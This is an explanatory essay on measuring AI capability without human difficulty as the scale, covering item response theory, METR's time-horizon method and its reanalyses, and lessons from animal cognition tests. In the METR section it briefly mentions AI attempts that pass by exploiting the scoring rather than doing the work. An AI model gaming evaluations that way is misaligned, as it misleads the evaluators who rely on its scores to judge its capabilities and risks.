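# Measuring AI capability without using human difficulty as the scale

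## What it means to measure a capability against human difficulty

AI evaluators find out what artificial intelligence systems can do by running them on a set of tasks and scoring the results. A standard set of tasks is called a benchmark. A new large language model (a system trained on text to produce more text) is usually released with scores on a dozen or more benchmarks. Most of these measures depend on people in some way. The tasks may come from school exams, they may be ranked by how many experts solve them, or the results may be expressed in hours of professional work. This is convenient because most readers have some sense of how hard a law exam is. But tasks that are easy for people can be hard for a machine, and vice versa. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* how comparative psychologists,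 who study the minds of animals, have long struggled with assumptions borrowed from human adults. Several research groups are now building difficulty scales for AI that do not start from human difficulty.

### Items, scores and capabilities

An item is a single task or question on which a system gets a score, such as a maze, an exam question, or a software bug to fix. Evaluators observe the score, either on one item or averaged over many. Difficulty is whatever property of an item goes with a lower chance of success. A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the pattern of scores.

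*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes to show how a score differs from a capability. A program that solves 80% of a set of mazes is poor if the mazes were tiny, but may be very good if they were enormous. Two programs that both reach 99% may still differ a great deal, because the set was too easy to separate them. A result about capability would be more like "reliably finds its way through mazes up to this size", and it would hold whatever mix of mazes the evaluator picked. To produce such a result, the evaluator has to know what makes a maze hard.

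Scores can also overstate a capability when the answers were in the training data, or understate it when something irrelevant, such as an awkward input format, interferes. Mitchell uses the psychologists' terms "performance" and "competence" to distinguish the score from the capability.

### The characteristic curve

The standard way to get from scores to an ability is to plot a system's probability of success against the difficulty of the items. This is the system's characteristic curve. If the difficulty scale is any good, the curve starts high on the left, where items are easy, and falls to the right in a stretched S. Evaluators usually fit it with the logistic function:

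P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here d is the difficulty of the item, θ (theta) is the ability of the system on the same scale, and a sets how steep the curve is. The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, multiplied by a. When the gap is zero the chance is 50%, so the ability estimate is the difficulty at which the system succeeds half the time. With a = 1, the chance is 73% on an item one unit easier than the system's ability, 27% on an item one unit harder, and 12% on an item two units harder. The 50% threshold is a convention and does not guarantee reliability. A system with an ability of 4 fails half of the items at level 4 and some of those at level 3.

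The formula comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that educational testers use to estimate both the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from one table of results. Testers usually draw the curve for a single question and let the students vary. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) distinguishes this from the curve for a single subject, where the questions vary. The second curve is more useful for describing an AI system.

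Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, plotted the results of Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, on about 3,800 items that mainly tested knowledge of natural science. They rated each item from 0 to 5 for how much of that knowledge it required. The model's average score was 62% and its fitted ability was 4.3. Repeating each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times would have lowered the average to below 40% but left the ability at 4.3, because repeating items doesn't change the success rate at their level.

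All of this assumes that success really does fall along the chosen scale.

### Six tasks in two orders

Suppose a hundred people and a hundred AI systems each attempt six tasks. Another machine, M, then attempts each task a hundred times.

| Task | People who succeed | AI systems that succeed | M's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the time from a photographed clock | 95% | 30% | 28% |
| Summarise a page of plain text | 85% | 95% | 98% |
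| Judge from a drawing whether six boxes fit in a suitcase | 70% | 15% | 10% |
| Work out the tax on a simple income | 50% | 70% | 81% |
| Translate a Finnish letter into Portuguese | 3% | 85% | 93% |
| Prove an inequality from a mathematics olympiad | 1% | 50% | 56% |

We can plot M's results twice, ordering the tasks from easiest to hardest, first by people's success on them and then by the other AI systems' success.

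| Position on the scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M's success, human order | 28% | 98% | 10% | 81% | 93% | 56% |
| M's success, machine order | 98% | 93% | 81% | 56% | 28% | 10% |

With the tasks in machine order, the curve is smooth. If we use position as the measure of difficulty, a logistic curve with an ability of 4.2 and a steepness of 1.2 fits all six points to within rounding. With the tasks in human order, the line crosses the 50% mark three times, and the best straight line through it slopes slightly upward, as though M improved as the tasks got harder. The same six hundred attempts by M give no ability estimate worth reporting in that order.

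The difference matters most for a task that M has not tried. Suppose 60% of people can do a seventh task. On the human order it belongs between the suitcase and the tax sum, where M's success rates are 10% and 81%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing about how M will do. Suppose instead that 60% of the AI systems can do it. Then it belongs between the tax sum and the proof, and it is reasonable to guess that M's success rate will be between 56% and 81%.

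The example favors the machine order by design, because M resembles the hundred systems that supplied it. A machine built on a different principle might have results that look erratic on that order and smooth on the human one, as most people's would. The example shows only that an order of difficulty is specific to the population that produced it.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimates the difficulty of every question in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of language models, then compares that ranking with common measures of difficulty, such as answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order, varied widely between benchmarks. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the same measure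 had a correlation of −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 on grade-school mathematics and −0.08 on the competition problems. The ranking based on language models also held for models that were not used to produce it. Models from the Qwen3 family did steadily worse from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

School grade, answer length and expert ratings are only stand-ins for human difficulty, since none of them directly measures the share of people who get a question right. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses results from actual test takers and finds that difficulty for people partly matches difficulty for models. The correlations ran from 0.32 to 0.56 on the best-matched group of reading questions, but on some other material the models were more confident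 of the right answer when the question was harder for people. *RIDE* (2025) also reports a gap between human difficulty ratings and model error rates in competition mathematics.

By contrast, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that the errors of people and machines do correlate, given a good proxy for difficulty. They cite experiments with addition and anagrams in which success followed a standard logistic curve. Both findings can be true, because human difficulty probably works well within a narrow family of tasks, where a longer sum is harder for anyone, but badly across families, where tasks like the clock and the Finnish letter have nothing in common.

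### Three human anchors

Measuring a capability against people can mean using human performance to choose the tasks, to order them, or to set the unit of the scale. Each of these uses is a human anchor.

The choice of tasks is the anchor that evaluators notice least. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, observe that language-model benchmarks often derive from tests for humans. Two of the best-known benchmarks are GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. The order is the anchor in the six-task example. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) includes this kind of order in a definition, ranking items by the probability that a competent human expert answers correctly at the first attempt. For the unit, Romero and colleagues propose levels based on how rare success is among people. An item's level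 is −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at it and B is a base they calibrate for each ability. With a base of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in a thousand at level 3.

A scale can stop using human difficulty and still depend on people in other ways. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated both capability and difficulty from AI results alone, by fitting the logistic formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. But people wrote or selected the benchmarks, so the choice of tasks is still largely human. The formula fits equally well if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, or if the whole scale stretches, so they fixed the scale by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. GPT-5 then scores about 2.6, which means little on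 its own. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes such a score as an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, on which differences make sense but "twice as much" does not. To make their scale readable, Ho and colleagues mapped it onto time horizons, which brought back a human unit (the human working time of tasks at which a system has an even chance of success).

Hernández-Orallo goes further and takes both the order of difficulty and its unit, bits, from the structure of the items. His items are sequences to continue, and many of them use weekdays, US presidents or the colours of the rainbow. Humans still choose the material, and he says that he ties the representations to human culture.

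The three anchors are not equally harmful. A human unit is fairly harmless, because changing the unit can stretch a scale without reordering the items on it. Romero and colleagues compare it to horsepower, which can also measure the power of a light bulb. A human order can ruin the curve, as it did for M. The harm from a human choice of tasks is harder to detect, because an ability that no human exam covers never appears in the results.

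### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scales

Education researchers drew a related distinction in the 1960s. A norm-referenced scale gives positions within a population, while a criterion-referenced scale describes what a person or system must do, regardless of who else can do it. FairTest's *Criterion- and Standards- Referenced Tests* gives the driving test as an example of a criterion-referenced test, because everyone who knows the rules and drives reasonably well can pass. A norm-referenced driving test would rank the candidates against each other, so half would rank below the middle however well they all drove.

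The same test score can have both a criterion-referenced and a norm-referenced interpretation. James Popham gives the example of a school spelling test in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). If a pupil spells 90% of the words correctly, the criterion-referenced interpretation is that the pupil has mastered about 90% of the year's list of 250 hard words. The norm-referenced interpretation compares the pupil with classmates, so the same score might be at the 98th percentile or the 30th. Popham insists that the two terms describe interpretations of scores, never the tests themselves.

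He also recounts how Robert Glaser came to introduce the distinction in 1963. During the Second World War, Glaser had ranked bomber-crew trainees against one another, which worked because their scores spread out. Later he worked with teaching materials so effective that nearly every student scored close to full marks, and the rankings became meaningless. AI benchmarks have the same problem when the leading systems all approach 100%.

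"Human-level" is a norm-referenced claim with people as the norm group. A scale built from AI results is also norm-referenced, with AI systems as the norm group, though it is easy to mistake for something more objective. Hernández-Orallo warns that if the set of subjects changes, all the estimated difficulties and abilities may change too. People are a more stable norm group, since the human population will change far less in five years than the population of AI systems. A scale can also combine criteria with a norm, as Romero and colleagues do by writing criteria for each level and then adding the human norm.

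### Where a scale can come from, and why forecasts depend on it

An evaluator can base a difficulty scale on human performance by recording how many people succeed at a task or how long they take. The evaluator can also calculate difficulty from the task's structure, such as the size of a maze or the length of the shortest rule that generates a pattern. Another option is to use a statistical model to infer difficulty from which AI systems pass and which fail. Or a human or machine judge can rate an item's demands, using a written rubric for how much of each ability the item requires.

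The choice matters for safety because, as Burden argues, the purpose of evaluation is prediction. Someone who tests a system for a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could enable severe harm through misuse or through the system's own actions, wants to know about situations the test did not contain. If the system fails at a laboratory step that any technician finds routine, an evaluator can conclude that it will fail at harder steps too only if its performance falls as tasks get harder for humans. That inference is unsound for a system like M, which can seldom read a clock but proves olympiad inequalities more often than not. Evaluators can also err in the other direction, by assuming that a system that succeeds at something people find very hard can do all the easier steps.

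As Hernández-Orallo points out, a scale built from AI results cannot rate the difficulty of an item that no system has yet solved. This matters because the most worrying capabilities are often ones that no system has yet shown. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where few models have scored well. Such an overestimate would make a dangerous capability seem further off than it is.

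Comparison with people is still necessary. Romero and colleagues call it critical for judging when AI can take over human work and for informing policy-makers about risk. To judge whether a system lets an amateur do what used to take a specialist, evaluators need to know what amateurs and specialists can do, whichever scale they use to rank the tasks.

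## Human completion time as the unit of difficulty

The best-known scale of AI capability ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the scale because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a professional two hours.

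Human completion time sets both the order of the tasks and the unit of the scale. The order makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Several groups have tested this on METR's data.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI will get. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that they have about five years of experience on average. When several people succeed at a task, METR ignores any failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. If nobody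 succeeds, or nobody tries, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help.

The tasks take people from about a second to 30 hours, and a computer can score them. Each has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily split among themselves. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour.

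Next METR tests the AI model. It gives the model a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and work through a task in many steps. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. The model then attempts every task in the main set, typically six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. The time the AI takes does not affect the result. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a model works for two hours.

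METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures. Alexander Barry gives the formula in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note for METR. It is equivalent to:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β (beta) is the slope. This is the logistic curve of the previous section, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. The logarithms mean that only ratios of times matter, so the step from 10 to 20 minutes is as large as the step from 10 to 20 hours. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single task, instead of 16 times.

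Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 2/3. For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4 and 1/β is 1.5. Raising 1/4 to the power of 1.5 gives 1/8, so the 80% horizon is an eighth of 12 hours, or 1.5 hours. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| Success rate | Horizon |
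|---|---|
| 20% | 96 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds |

These numbers are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon in the example would be 3 hours. The headline figure leaves out the slope, which matters a great deal to anyone who needs reliable work.

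The bottom row is only an extrapolation of the curve. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), another note for METR, that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If design errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

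GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the 50% mainly reflects which tasks GPT-5 can do, and repeated attempts at the same task will usually end the same way.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across the whole dataset, a model's attempts at the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent and human time gave the right odds for each task, this would happen in about 60% of cases. Something about the individual tasks, other than how long they take humans, therefore determines many of the results.

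### Time Horizon 1.1 and the November 2026 update

The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 on the original suite of 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and the other 26 have estimated times.

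When METR changed its tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

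This suite also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), published that March, she called her forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

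On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The tasks in the new suite are much longer and more open-ended. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

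Results were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If length were all that mattered, a model with a week-long horizon should succeed more often than not at designing an evaluation, which may well take a person less than a week. The horizon applies to software tasks with checkable answers, so METR had to test other kinds of work to find this weakness.

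### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Human completion time ranks METR's software tasks roughly by how difficult they are for models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the measure, reported that the time experts took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian found the same, with one large exception.

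Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead relate the two with a flexible curve, which can flatten but not fall as human time increases. Their statistical model fits this curve while estimating how hard each task is for AI from the pattern of passes and failures.

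The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the task families, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the families left out. It predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch mainly affects how we read the history of the trend and has little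 effect on estimates for recent systems. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the line should stay straight beyond 30 hours. There could be another flat stretch among tasks that take a week or a month, and a model's horizon could then jump from one end of it to the other with little change in ability.

Their model also gives each AI system an ability score on the scale of AI difficulty, before any conversion to minutes. When they shifted and stretched these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's values almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The corrected time horizons matched less well. METR's chart would therefore look much the same with a unitless ability score on its vertical axis, and the human times mostly label that axis in hours. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse, taking tasks that nobody has timed and estimating how long people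 would need based on how hard the tasks are for AI systems.

The relation between human completion time and model success weakens outside software. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success at it, though price should roughly track how long the work takes. Kwa doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian note that human time also predicted success poorly in METR's own attempt to apply the method to questions about videos and in a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of work tasks. As with other kinds of human difficulty, ranking tasks by human time seems to predict model success within a family of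 similar tasks but not across families.

#### Why length might matter

A long task gives more opportunities for a fatal mistake. Suppose a model has the same chance of making one during each minute's worth of human work. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, this curve gives an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, compared with 1.5 hours in the logistic example. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, so it was not possible to tell from the data which was right. The study treats a horizon as a summary of one benchmark, dependent on the people who supplied the times and on the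 family of tasks, rather than as a measurement of a mechanism.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) used METR's records of individual runs to look for the reason human completion time predicts AI success. It found no evidence that the risk of failure declines as a model gets further into a task. But the analysis effectively assumes that a short task behaves like the beginning of a long one, and this assumption failed when the study tested it on a task built for the purpose. Nobody has yet explained why human time is as good a predictor as it is.

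#### What else makes a task hard

Some other property of the tasks might account for what human time leaves unexplained. In June 2026 a researcher looked for one using METR's medium and long tasks. The researcher calculated how far the success of four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) departed from what their time-horizon curves predicted. GPT-5.4 then explored each task and rated it on about 25 properties, most of them yes-or-no, including whether the task resembled typical training material, whether the model could check its own score with little effort, and whether the task needed new ideas.

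The three task properties that the researcher had picked in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Of the other properties, only one had an effect that was clearly in the expected direction. Models did somewhat better than predicted on tasks that they could solve by combining known approaches, but this effect was barely significant, and on only one of three statistical measures.

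This is weak evidence that no such property exists, because the tasks are all similar, errors in the human times would blur any pattern, and the ratings may have been poor. The researcher still believes that models are much better at some kinds of task than others. For now, though, running the model is almost the only way for an evaluator to find out which two-hour tasks it will fail.

#### Failures on easy tasks

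On an ideal difficulty scale, a system would never fail at tasks below some level. Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues looked for such a level in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024. The models they tested made more errors as tasks got harder for people, but they made some errors even at the lowest levels of difficulty.

The models in that study are now old, but Barry found in METR's data that models from early 2026 also occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. The two results come from different kinds of task, so we can't tell from them how much the rate of easy errors has fallen.

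These failures also distort the time horizon. Unless the logistic curve is shallow, it predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, which makes even a few failures there extremely improbable. Fitting the data therefore flattens the whole curve, and for a strong model this moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Barry showed this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

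He tried about ten other ways of fitting the results, including curves that allow for a small constant rate of failure. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. For a model near the top of the suite, the better-known 50% figure partly reflects mistakes on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

### How good are the human times?

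"Human time" is a less exact unit than it sounds. It is the time that a few contractors needed to complete a task, or an estimate of how long they would need. Usually about four people attempt a task, and Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of tasks with no usable measured time. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. For a task with a true length of two hours, a single attempt could easily take 40 minutes or six hours.

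Random errors of this size inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that METR overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam are disproportionately lucky. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. With METR's standard curve, the correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. He considers the method very uncertain and could not rule out reductions from 0% to 60% for the best models.

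METR's treatment of failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone works on a task for five hours and gives up, the task evidently takes that person more than five hours, but the attempt doesn't affect the recorded time. Kwa defends this choice by arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, including the failed attempts and carrying the uncertainty in each human time through to the final result.

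| Change to the human times | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Include failed human attempts | 50% horizons rise by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Use an ordinary average | Average task times rise by about 25% | Kwa |
| Cap all tasks at 8 hours | 50% horizons of recent models fall by 10–15% | Barry |
| Correct for random errors | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls by 25–40% | Barry |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

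Completion times also depend on who is timed. Kwa expects that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. Contractors also start each task without prior context, whereas most professionals already know the code they work on. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and a long-serving employee might need much less time. A time horizon is norm-referenced in this respect, with METR's contractors as the norm group.

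Other evaluators have similar problems, and many publish less about their methods. In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines, meaning human results collected for comparison with AI. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm claims about differences between people and AI. METR at least publishes its data, so outsiders such as Nguyen and Fithian, or ErnestScribbler, can reanalyse it.

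### The case for human time

The strongest reason to keep the unit is that people understand it. GPT-5's score of 2.6 on Ho and colleagues' index needs explaining, but its time horizon of a little over two hours means something even to a legislator with no interest in statistics. Cotra calls METR's approach the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive, but warns against taking any particular figure literally.

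Human time also has an economic meaning. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. Employers pay for labor by the hour and plan projects in weeks, while a difficulty scale calculated from a task's internal structure would have no such connection to the economy. But the connection is loose. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can safely hand over 12-hour tasks, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because a model that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, making each intervention take longer.

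Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR-style time horizons have moved far from those measured in companies' own work. By his calculation, METR-style estimates at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His METR-style figures are converted from a different capability index, so the ratios compare an extrapolation with company data on a different kind of work. A gap of that size is still plausible, given how much horizons vary between domains. This variation is a reason to specify which tasks a horizon refers to, and the same would be true of a scale in any other unit.

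The best evidence for the measure is the trend. Progress has been so large that even serious errors in the human times make little difference to its rate. The horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 some 35 months later, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was only 6 hours, there were 6.7 doublings, or one every 5.2 months, so the doubling time is only about 15% longer. An error that changed every task's time by the same proportion wouldn't affect the doubling time at all, because it would change every horizon by that proportion too.

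ErnestScribbler's results support this. The horizons changed considerably, and their confidence intervals widened by 14% once they included the uncertainty in the human times, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian criticize the individual estimates but don't dispute the exponential growth either.

Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that benchmark scores may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, which a claim about the speed of progress requires. Hours do show how much longer one task is than another, but the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that equal ratios of human time need not be equal gains in ability. The trend supports the narrower claim that the length of the software tasks AI can do has grown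 exponentially, which is useful enough for many decisions about labor and risk.

Two things could still bias the estimated doubling time. The first is an error in the human times that grows with task length. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. Kwa reports a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most long tasks have only estimated times. The second is the choice of tasks. Moving to Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, a bigger change than any ErnestScribbler produced by varying the human times.

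A trend that holds up under reanalysis can still change over time. The original paper extrapolated a doubling every seven months to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. A 40-hour horizon in November 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in the middle of 2027.

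## What animal research learned about fair tests

Comparative psychologists testing an animal can credit it with an ability it lacks or miss one it has. Early researchers worried mainly about giving too much credit. But *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) describes the history of the field as largely one of finding abilities in species that had failed some earlier test.

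### Crediting an ability that is absent

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts examined him in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was usually right when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and usually wrong otherwise. Pfungst noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then straightened up without realizing it when the count reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them straighten up.

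Hans was skilled at reading people's movements, not at arithmetic. Watching more of his ordinary performances would never have exposed the mistake, because a horse that could add and a horse that could read people would both have given correct answers. Pfungst needed conditions in which the two would answer differently.

C. Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule against this kind of mistake in 1894. Under Morgan's Canon, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Abramson (2023), in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*, still teaches it to students as a caution. The rule is only a starting assumption, and researchers need an experiment to find out whether the simpler explanation is true. Goto (2025) recommends stating the simple rival explanation, nicknamed a killjoy hypothesis, before collecting data. For example, a rat that frees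 a trapped companion may feel empathy, or it may just like company. If it only wants company, it should help less when it already has plenty.

The Canon is less useful when an animal fails a test. The animal may be unable to solve the problem or unable to see it. Both explanations are simple, so the Canon gives no reason to prefer either.

### Missing an ability that is present

One of the most common tests gives an animal a string with food tied to the far end. *The string-pulling paradigm in comparative psychology* counts over 200 studies of more than 160 species of birds and mammals. Researchers usually lay the strings flat for mammals and hang them vertically for birds, so a difference in results between the two groups could come from the layout.

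In 1967 Benjamin Beck gave four gibbons problems in which they had to pull strings to get food. Gibbons are small apes that swing from branches by their long hands, and Cunningham (2006), in *Cognitive Flexibility in Gibbons (Hylobatidae)*, explains that Beck raised the ends of the strings because gibbons would have had trouble picking them up from a flat surface. The simplest problem took them about 9 seconds on average. The hardest took 94 seconds, because the gibbon had to pull the string in a way that first moved the food further away. All four solved the hardest problem, though one gibbon never solved an intermediate problem.

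Beck raised the strings from the start, though people often tell this story as if the gibbons had failed until he raised them. The experiment shows that gibbons can solve string problems with an apparatus that suits their hands, but Beck would have had to test them with flat strings too to find out how much the raising helped.

The gibbons' success also didn't show what they understood. They all pulled a string that had no food attached. Beck thought they were interested in the string itself, but Cunningham suggests that they may not have grasped the connection between string and food. On the hardest problem, they pulled the wrong end first in 11 of 12 trials. The experiment could correct an underestimate of gibbons, but a researcher who took their success as proof of understanding could still overestimate them.

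A test is species-fair if a subject cannot fail it just because the apparatus, instructions or incentives suit another kind of subject. Raised strings make the apparatus fairer to gibbons, but an animal may also fail because of its senses or its interests. Both problems have affected the mirror test, which Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. He marked animals' faces where they could see the mark only in a mirror. Chimpanzees touched the mark, which suggested that they recognized themselves, but monkeys ignored it.

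Daniel Povinelli reported in 1989 that two Asian elephants had failed the mirror self-recognition test, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, tried again with three females at the Bronx Zoo. The new mirror was eight feet square and stood inside the elephants' yard, according to the Emory Report. One elephant, Happy, touched a visible mark above her right eye but ignored an invisible one above her left (Softpedia, *Elephants are capable of self-awareness*). The invisible mark controlled for the feel and smell of the paint. The other two elephants did not pass.

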